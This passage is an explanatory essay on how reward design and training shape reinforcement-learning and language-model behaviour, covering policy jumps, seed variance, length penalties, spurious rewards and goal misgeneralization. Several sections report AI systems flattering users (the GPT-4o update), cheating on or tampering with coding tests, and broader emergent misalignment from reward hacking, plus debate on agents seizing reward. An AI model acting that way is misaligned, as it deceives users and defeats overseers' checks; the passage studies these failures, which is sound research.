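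A higher temperature would make the change gentler, but the agent would collect less reward. To bring Xu's limit down to 0.1 in this example, α would have to be 5. With two actions, the bonus for choosing at random would then be about 3.5 per step, more than three times the largest reward in this task, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent would therefore give up a lot of reward to stay unpredictable. The original jump could have reduced the return by at most 2 out of 100, so a designer who cares only about return may do better to accept it. Xu notes that a smoothed policy is less decisive and may give noticeable probability to subtly flawed answers whose values are close to the best.

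### Staying close to a reference model

Developers of language models usually add a different penalty, for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities differ from the reference model's. If we treat a whole answer as a single action, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to

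(its probability under the reference model) × e^(reward/β)

When two answers have the same reward, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, so Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker. It favours whichever answer was more likely under the reference model, even if that answer is worse. If the reference model usually produces made-up justifications, and the reward doesn't distinguish them from sound reasoning, the trained model will keep producing them.

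When the rewards differ, the effect depends heavily on β. A difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds in favour of the better-rewarded answer by e^0.5, or about 1.6, if β is 0.1, and by e^5, or about 148, if β is 0.01. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the reference model gives the better-rewarded one 1% of the time. That rises to only 1.6% under the stronger penalty (β = 0.1), but to 60% under the weaker one (β = 0.01). With the weaker penalty, an error of 0.05 in the reward would therefore determine the model's most common answer.

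### A failure of encoding, or encoded indifference?

One interpretation of these jumps is that a reward function fails to encode behaviour. If rewards of 1.001 and 1.000 lead to one policy and swapping them leads to another, the reward seems a poor record of what the designer wanted. The other interpretation is that the reward encodes indifference or near-indifference, although the designer had a preference.

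The mathematics mostly supports the second interpretation. In a finite problem, a small enough change in reward never makes a suboptimal action optimal, because every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by some positive amount, and a small enough change can't close that gap. It can only remove some of the tied actions from the set of best ones. Someone who really considers two actions equally good has no reason to object to either.

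Abrupt changes in the best choice also occur without reward functions. Someone who finds two trains equally convenient will take whichever is a penny cheaper, and will switch if the other becomes cheaper. The switch happens because the person has to choose one train, so it would still happen if we described their preferences without numbers. The values of the trains change only slightly, as do the returns of policies after a small change in reward. On the strict reading of the reward hypothesis, the reward must reproduce the whole ranking of policies, and a small change in reward reorders only policies with nearly equal returns.

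The first interpretation is stronger when we consider how precisely a designer can specify a reward. Few people could say whether the penalty for a step in the grid should be 0.044 or 0.046, but that choice determines whether the robot accepts a 2.6% or a 12.2% chance of the wrong exit. A designer who knows only that the penalty should be about 0.045 can't tell which behaviour is optimal. The designer also can't tell from the reward function alone where this will happen, because the action gap depends on Q-values, and finding those requires solving the problem.

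In such a case, the designer can compare the two policies and decide whether the difference matters. If it doesn't, the jump is harmless. If the designer minds the extra risk, the sensitivity came from a mistake in the reward, because the penalty at the −1 exit was too small. With a suitably larger penalty, the long way round is clearly better at either step cost.

Sometimes the reward can't be corrected. For the tea and coffee robot, any Markov reward that makes both wanted policies optimal makes the unwanted ones optimal too. A tiny change can then make one of the unwanted policies the only optimal one. The owner prefers the wanted policies, but no Markov reward on those states can express that preference. The proof that no suitable reward exists is what counts against the reward hypothesis in this case, and it doesn't depend on how the optimal policy responds to small changes.

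## What small reward changes do to trained systems

The jumps described so far are in the optimal policy, and only experiments can show whether learned policies also jump when the reward changes slightly. The natural experiment is to train two agents on slightly different rewards and compare their behaviour. Two agents trained on the same reward also behave differently, so the comparison means little until that difference has been measured.

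### How much identical runs differ

Training involves many random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights and the actions the agent tries. A number called the seed determines these choices, so researchers can vary them while keeping everything else the same. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to make a simulated two-legged cheetah run, using the same algorithm, reward and settings but ten different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. A standard test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence that two methods differ. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some are bound to put most of the better runs in one group. But published comparisons at the time often used fewer than five runs, or only the best few of a larger number.

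Henderson and colleagues also multiplied the reward by a constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Yet the DDPG algorithm failed to learn the cheetah task when the constant was below 0.01. The effect varied across environments and depended on how the network scaled its internal signals.

The spread between seeds varies a lot from one system to another. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), two runs of a language model with about a billion parameters solved 47.0% and 50.3% of school mathematics problems. Three runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% over six mathematics benchmarks, though on one benchmark they ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), the seed hardly mattered, since the three runs at each learning rate tested either all trained stably or all broke down in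 the same batch.

The size of the effect also depends on what researchers measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares three runs of supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, on a 35-billion-parameter model. Accuracy differed by 7.7 points between runs, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. All three models consistently reasoned in Greek, using 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers missing the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

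### One bonus, six runs

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports repeated comparisons of two rewards for training a language model, Qwen3-8B, to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One reward gave 1 for a correct decision. The other raised this to 1.3 if cutting the model's written reasoning short would have changed the decision. The bonus was meant to make the decisions depend more on the reasoning.

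To measure that dependence, Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with neutral filler and counted how often the decision changed. They then kept the first half of the reasoning and counted again. The difference between the two rates is the dependence gap, and they measured it in three runs for each reward:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
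| with the bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The second pair of runs alone would have suggested that the bonus raised the gap by 0.18, and the third pair alone that it lowered the gap by about 0.05. Before any reinforcement learning, the model's gap was +0.126, higher than in all six trained versions. The gap within each run was statistically significant, but that test only rules out luck in the choice of test questions. Mendi and Bent conclude that a comparison of rewards must use the number of training runs, not questions, as its sample size.

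Repeated runs can also reveal a real effect. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tests a method that redistributes credit among a model's correct answers. Across three seeds, the single-attempt success rate on competition problems changed by −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points, showing no clear effect. But the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rose with every seed, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The main experiment used the seed with the largest gain on both measures.

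### Xu's experiments

Xu tried to observe the policy cliff directly in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general matters, and a separate reward model scored the answers for each category. Xu trained two versions on identical data but slightly modified the safety reward model for one of them. The two versions scored very differently on a range of safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data.

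For another version, Xu kept the original reward models but removed about 200 training prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. This version's scores also differed a lot from the original's. Near-ties are plausible on such prompts, because a refusal may score well for harmlessness and an answer for helpfulness. But both versions used the same reward functions, so this result concerns sensitivity to training data.

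Xu plots the scores but doesn't report repeat runs with different seeds. Training in a second software framework gave comparable learning curves and final performance, which suggests that results varied modestly between runs but doesn't measure that variation on these benchmarks. Xu acknowledges that random noise in training causes differences between runs and that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests. Xu doesn't say how large the "slight" modification was. A change that is small on average could still be large on the answers that training makes more likely.

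Even with perfect seed control, the experiment would show a large effect, not a discontinuity. To find a discontinuity, Xu would have had to train a series of models with smaller and smaller modifications and check whether the change in behaviour stayed large. The training also included a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which turns any jump into a continuous change. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, so that change could still have been very steep.

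Xu is more cautious about a second body of evidence. Liang and colleagues found that removing one dataset from a mixture, such as a set of science questions, led to large and uneven changes in scores on other tests. Xu treats the mixture as a way of reshaping the overall reward, and calls the results suggestive but not a strict proof, because nobody knows whether removing a dataset changes that reward a little or a lot.

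### A penalty for the wrong length

There is better evidence that a modest extra term can steer a model when developers add it on purpose. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem and trained the model on the reward

r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

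An answer that misses the target by 100 tokens loses 0.03, and one that misses by 1,000 loses 0.3.

After 700 training steps, the average length of answers to mathematics problems was within about 3% of the target. Individual answers were further off, with a root-mean-square error of 18%, but long and short answers offset each other in the average. On general reasoning and knowledge questions, which were not in the training data, the average length was off by 20% to 40%. The trained model also reasoned differently at different lengths, using words associated with checking and self-correction about twice as often in answers of 4,096 tokens as in answers of 512.

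The training algorithm helps explain why such a small term has so much influence. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its standard form, it also divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward depends only on correctness and every answer is correct, the rewards are all equal and the model has no difference to learn from. If the length penalty is added, and half the answers miss the target by 100 tokens and half by 200, their rewards are 0.97 and 0.94. The average is 0.955 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. A group with no length penalty and half its answers right gets the same adjusted scores, so when every answer is correct, a reward difference of 0.03 can affect training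 as much as the difference of 1 between a right and a wrong answer.

The length penalty can outweigh correctness, although Xu describes it as a tie-breaker. A correct answer that misses its target by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Training targets ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens, so this could happen when a hard problem had a very short target. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version with a maximum length instead of an exact one. In that version, wrong answers earn 0 and correct ones earn between 0 and 1, depending on length, so a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one.

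Aggarwal and Welleck describe one training run for each version. That is enough to support their main result, that a single trained model can write answers of about 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens on request, because a lucky seed can't explain that control over length. The exact-length model also scored about 1% below a similar model trained without the penalty. A change of seed could easily produce that difference, so one run per version doesn't show that the penalty lowered accuracy.

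Other developers have since adopted the method. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses the same penalty with a few fixed length targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn. The Korean model described in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) was trained for about 300 steps on the exact-length reward and then about 100 on the maximum-length one. *QLPO* (2026) controls length by changing how answers are sampled during training rather than by adding a reward term. In a comparison of three seeds, it shortened answers by 27.0% in one model and 48.9% in another, while the differences in accuracy were no larger than the spread between seeds.

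A model can get worse at following instructions when its reward has no term for doing so. Xu cites experiments by Fu and colleagues, who trained four Qwen models to reason better. The share of correct answers rose in all four models, in one case from 13.6% to 28.4%. The share of answers that met every constraint in the user's request fell in all four, from 16.0% to 10.5% in that same model. Two of the other falls were under one percentage point, so the fall across all four models is better evidence than the result from any one.

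### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

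OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the use of memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

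An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal gives 0.6 to a frank answer and 0.5 to a flattering one, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores 0.58 and the flattering one 0.56. At 30%, the frank answer scores 0.57 and the flattering one 0.59. The two answers tie at 25%, so several small changes could together reverse the ranking even if none of them would do so alone.

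It is unknown whether anything like this happened. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". The company doesn't give the weights of the signals or report a version of the update without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed. It says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. The tests before release didn't measure sycophancy, so no one can tell whether it increased suddenly or gradually. Those tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

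OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was simpler. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubts that people understand all the ways it can go wrong.

### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced an odder habit to one reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) connects the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

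The instructions for that personality asked for playful language, so they could have caused some of the goblin references even without the reward. To check, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. A creature in a metaphor barely affects whether an answer is correct or helpful, so a slight preference in one reward could decide between answers that were otherwise nearly tied.

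The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblins also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. A policy could have been optimal for the rewards without carrying the habit over. OpenAI suspects the habit spread through a loop in which the company trained later models on the model's own answers, and it found many mentions of creatures in the data for GPT-5.5.

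This diagnosis is better supported than the one for sycophancy, because the comparison shows what a specific reward favoured. The habit also grew over several generations of models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data at the same time, so the size of each effect is unknown. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

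### Errors that appear in larger models

A slightly wrong reward that looks harmless in a small model can cause problems in a larger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine plausible but inaccurate proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy, then scored them with the intended reward. With five of the proxies, performance on the intended reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it dropped abruptly at a certain size.

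In one traffic task, the program controlled some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance to the traffic, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This let the many cars already on the motorway keep up their speed, which raised the average even though the stopped cars made no progress.

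The sudden drop came from increasing the size of the network while the reward stayed fixed, so it isn't the discontinuity in Xu's theorem. Blocking the slip road had always scored better on the proxy, but the small networks hadn't found that strategy. A designer who tested the proxy only on small networks would have seen no problem. Checking that the two rewards usually agree wouldn't have reliably revealed the problem either, because in most of the tasks they remained strongly correlated even when optimising the proxy did harm.

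Some inaccurate proxies did no damage. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks still got higher game scores because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. Pan and colleagues compare networks of different sizes but describe no repeat runs with different seeds. A decline over a range of sizes is hard to attribute to chance, but the exact size at which performance drops could well change with the seed.

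### Reward models that differ only in seed

Developers can also change a reward without meaning to, by retraining the model that computes it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of such retraining on reward models that learn from people's preferences. They pretrained five copies of a language model and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, using a different random seed each time, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were almost equally accurate on new examples of the same kind as the training data. The largest models for judging summaries, for example, had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

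Eisenstein and colleagues then had the reward models pick the best of 16 candidate answers. Two reward models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. This test involves no policy training, so the disagreement can only come from the rewards. Reward models from other pretraining seeds also gave the winning answers clearly lower scores than the model that had picked them, so the models were doing more than choosing between equally good answers.

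Reinforcement learning widened these disagreements. Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants on five reward models that differed in pretraining seed. With three of them, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Part of the difference between those three and the other two may be due to chance in the assistants' own training.

One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with reward models that shared a pretrained network but differed in their final layer's starting values and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that varying the pretraining seed works better. In a best-of-64 test on summaries, an automatic judge preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 90% of the time with five pretraining seeds, 87.3% with five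 fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% with a single reward model. But averaging can't remove an error that all the reward models share, and after reinforcement learning on the averaged reward, summaries were twice as long as before.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten reward models on top of the same frozen language model, so that only about 2,000 trainable parameters in each can differ. It compares the gap between the scores for a preferred answer and a rejected one, because adding a constant to every score would be harmless and leave that gap unchanged. The gap still varied substantially from one reward model to another.

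## Why the same reward can produce different learned behaviour

The same reward function can produce different learned policies because the policy also depends on the starting model, the algorithm, the actions the agent tries, the situations it meets, and chance.

### Reward as an update

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, don't work out which policy is optimal. They sample actions, observe the rewards, and make the sampled actions more or less likely. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write the update as

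new p(a) ∝ p(a) × e^(η × A(a))

Here p(a) is the current probability of action a in some state, η is the step size, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A(a) is the sum of the advantages of the samples that chose a, divided by the total number of samples and by p(a), so it is zero if no sample chose a. In GRPO, a sample's advantage measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

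Suppose an agent chooses between left, which earns 1, and right, which earns 2. It samples one action per update and uses the raw reward as the advantage. It starts with a 99% probability of going left, and the learning rate η is 0.1. If it samples left, the weight of left rises from 0.99 to 0.99 × e^(0.1/0.99) = 1.095, while the weight of right stays at 0.01. After rescaling, the probability of right has fallen from 1% to 0.9%, and each further try at left lowers it again. Multiplying the probabilities of going left at every step gives a 90% chance that the agent never tries right, however long it trains. Trying right once would make it switch, because the update divides by p(a), which is very small for a rare action.

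An agent that started with equal probabilities would have only about a 0.2% chance of never going right. The algorithm also matters. If GRPO draws a group of 16 samples and all of them go left, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the probability of going right stays at 1% until a sample goes right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, note that such uninformative groups are common. If the probability of going right started at one in a million, it would take about 62,500 groups on average to get a sample that went right. The reward function and the optimal policy are the same in all these cases.

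### Turner's argument

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner concluded from this use of reward that trained agents will mostly not seek reward for its own sake. He also concluded that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of updates than as a statement of how good outcomes are.

Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because the presses have never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the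 task without getting the reward.

Training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, but those agents need not aim at reward. Turner draws an analogy with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward.

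Some algorithms are guaranteed to reach an optimal policy eventually. Turner argues that these guarantees don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is a program that plans by predicting the reward of each option and choosing the option with the highest prediction. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that any trained system resembles it. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment.

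Language models are a harder case for Turner's argument. The rubbish robot began training with no information about reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about it. The model can therefore reason from the start about how to get a high reward, and further training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that the effect of this earlier training still needed analysis.

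Whether agents seek reward is a separate question from whether reward determines their policy. If the can-collecting robot keeps a table of Q-values and tries every action often enough, it will settle on the optimal policy from any starting point. Its policy then follows from the reward, the discount factor and the environment, although the robot has no concept of reward. Two agents that wanted only reward could still behave differently if they had tried different actions and held different beliefs about what earns it. The reward hypothesis is not a claim about motives, so evidence that trained models rarely seek reward does not count against it.

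Turner's claim about updates bears more directly on the hypothesis. In the earlier choice between left and right, subtracting 1.5 from both rewards makes left earn −0.5 and right earn 0.5. The old and new reward functions rank policies the same way, so they express the same goal, but they train the agent differently. Under the new rewards, each try at left makes left less likely, so the agent is certain to try right eventually.

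This leaves open whether reward can express how good outcomes are. The Markov reward theorem gives the conditions under which some set of numbers matches a person's preferences, and those numbers still match when they are used to update a network. But Turner is right that a designer who has found such numbers can't assume that training will produce the policy those numbers rank highest.

### Random rewards and the starting model

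The most striking evidence that the starting model matters comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, on the same problems with five different rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The gains after 300 steps were:

| Answers that earn a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
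|---|---|
| correct answers | 29.1 |
| answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| answers that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| answers that put something in the requested box | 13.8 |

The random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so every policy has the same expected return and is therefore optimal. The reward encodes no goal, so the improvement must come from something else.

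Shao and colleagues trained ten models. The wrong-answer and random rewards almost never improved the Llama and OLMo models, and some got worse. One difference was that the Qwen mathematics model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

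Shao and colleagues also forced the untrained model to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any reward. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate without code, and rewarding wrong answers made it use code less, whereas the same reward made the mathematics model use code more.

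It is less clear how random rewards can strengthen a habit, since the advantages average zero. Shao and colleagues suggest that the cause is clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can raise a probability, typically to a 20% relative increase. A word with a probability of 50% reaches the limit at 60%. For a word with a probability of 85%, the limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. Clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. When they switched clipping off, the runs no longer improved reliably, though performance with individual random seeds rose or fell by chance.

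Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that the model had probably seen the test during its earlier training. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses and so carried more information than a plain 0 or 1.

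They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only raised the model to the accuracy it already had without the usual chat formatting. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers underestimated how well their starting models performed.

Chen and colleagues dispute both explanations, clipping and contamination. In their repeated runs with random rewards, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers also improved, but its base model and the stronger model both show contamination on MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule contamination out. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also have seen the test but didn't achieve similar gains, so contamination alone doesn't seem to explain them.

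Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They calculate the average damage as c(G − c)/G, where c is the number of correct answers in a group of G. In a group of 16, that is 4 with 8 correct answers and 1.75 with 14. However, the useful signal from a correct reward would be the same size, so on average a random reward leaves no useful signal in either case. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve.

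*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers of the network that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi still considered the cause an open question in October 2026. Shao and colleagues warn in their revised abstract that such gains may not reflect "genuine capability improvements". All the competing explanations rely on a habit, memory or skill that the model had before this training began.

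How much a partly wrong reward harms training also depends on the starting model. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

Earlier training can determine whether a model learns to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied this in Countdown-Code, a small environment where a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the test that checks the solution. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. When six models first imitated worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, two of them, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real success rate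 collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from an accurate reward because its training situations are too similar. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the classic example, using the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and everything else earns 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

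The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level. The more often they had placed the coin randomly during training, the less often the agent missed it. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), even agents trained with coins placed randomly only within the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they appeared.

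In the training levels, running to the end and fetching the coin earn exactly the same reward, so if one policy is optimal there, the other is too. Learning to run to the end therefore doesn't show that the agent failed to find an optimal policy in training. Similarly, the tea and coffee robot behind a locked door earns the same reward under policies that differ only in the room it never enters. In CoinRun, however, the two policies earn different rewards once the coin moves, since only the coin earns 10. The agent received no updates from such levels, so its behaviour there depended on how the network happened to generalise.

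### The same reward under a different prompt

For a language model, the situation includes the prompt. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner changed the prompt between generating answers and training on them. They first instructed a model to cheat on coding tests, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. They then discarded the answers that cheated and trained the model on the honest ones, with the instruction removed. This works like a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for cheating. The trained model nevertheless had a stronger tendency to cheat, even on tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

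The likely reason is that training strengthened the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that half of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case, 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the test cases was wrong. GRPO can also strengthen both the reasoning and the answer, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the reasoning considers cheating and rejects it, rewarding the honest answer also makes reasoning about cheating more likely.

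Azarbal and others have since used the technique in the opposite direction. They generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then reinforce those answers under a more permissive prompt. They aim to make the model behave well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on coding tasks where cheating earned full reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding tests. When the researchers kept the reward the same but said in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but showed far less of the other misbehaviour.

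The prompt is part of the state in which the model acts. Rewarding a model for cheating when the prompt allows it therefore strengthens the same action as rewarding it for cheating when the prompt forbids it, but in a different state. The reward doesn't specify how far the change should spread to other prompts. Good behaviour under ordinary prompts doesn't prove that the model has stopped misbehaving under others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

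### Rewards for limited learners

If the learned policy depends on the learner, the best reward for training may differ from the designer's goal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an animal in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its success depended only on how well it kept hunger away. The researchers searched for the reward function that made a learning animal most successful, and found that it penalised thirst as well as hunger. The penalty for thirst helped the animal learn to drink before eating.

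*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) defines the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the most evolutionary success across a range of environments. For an agent with unlimited time and computing power in a known environment, no reward could do better than the measure of success itself, because its optimal policy is by definition the most successful one. A different reward can help only because the agent is limited. Its usefulness, like that of a bonus for capturing a queen in chess, doesn't show that the original reward failed to express the goal.

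Human designers make such adjustments by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this can overfit a reward function to a learning algorithm and its settings. A designer may adjust the rewards until one algorithm performs well, but another algorithm, or the same one with a different step size, may then do worse than it would have with some other reward. They found such overfitting both in computational experiments and when they watched experts design rewards.

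Booth and colleagues report that the experts also misunderstood the reward values, typically using them to judge how good each action was in each state, though the algorithms maximise cumulative reward. Suppose the simulated animal gets 1 for each step when it isn't hungry, and 0.5 for each step when it is hungry but not thirsty, because that seems halfway to success. Staying beside the water then earns 0.5 per step. If travelling between food and water keeps the animal fed for four steps in ten but leaves it hungry and thirsty for the other six, travelling earns an average of 0.4 per step. The optimal policy is therefore to stay by the water and never eat. This reward fails to express the goal, so a better learner would find the wrong policy more reliably.

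### What is optimal and what training finds

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that nearly all of this is irrelevant. Sutton's hypothesis is about what maximises expected reward, not whether any particular method will find it. Right is better than left even if the agent never tries right. The CoinRun agent is rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it is, so the designer needed more varied levels, not a different reward function.

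The reply is correct as a defence of the hypothesis, because none of these experiments produced a goal that no reward function could express. But designers rely on a broader claim when they expect a correct reward to produce the intended behaviour.

Defenders who reply that failures in training don't refute the hypothesis also can't treat successes in training as confirming it. A large rise in a model's mathematics score after it is rewarded for correct answers doesn't by itself show that the reward captured the goal, since random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the same rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.
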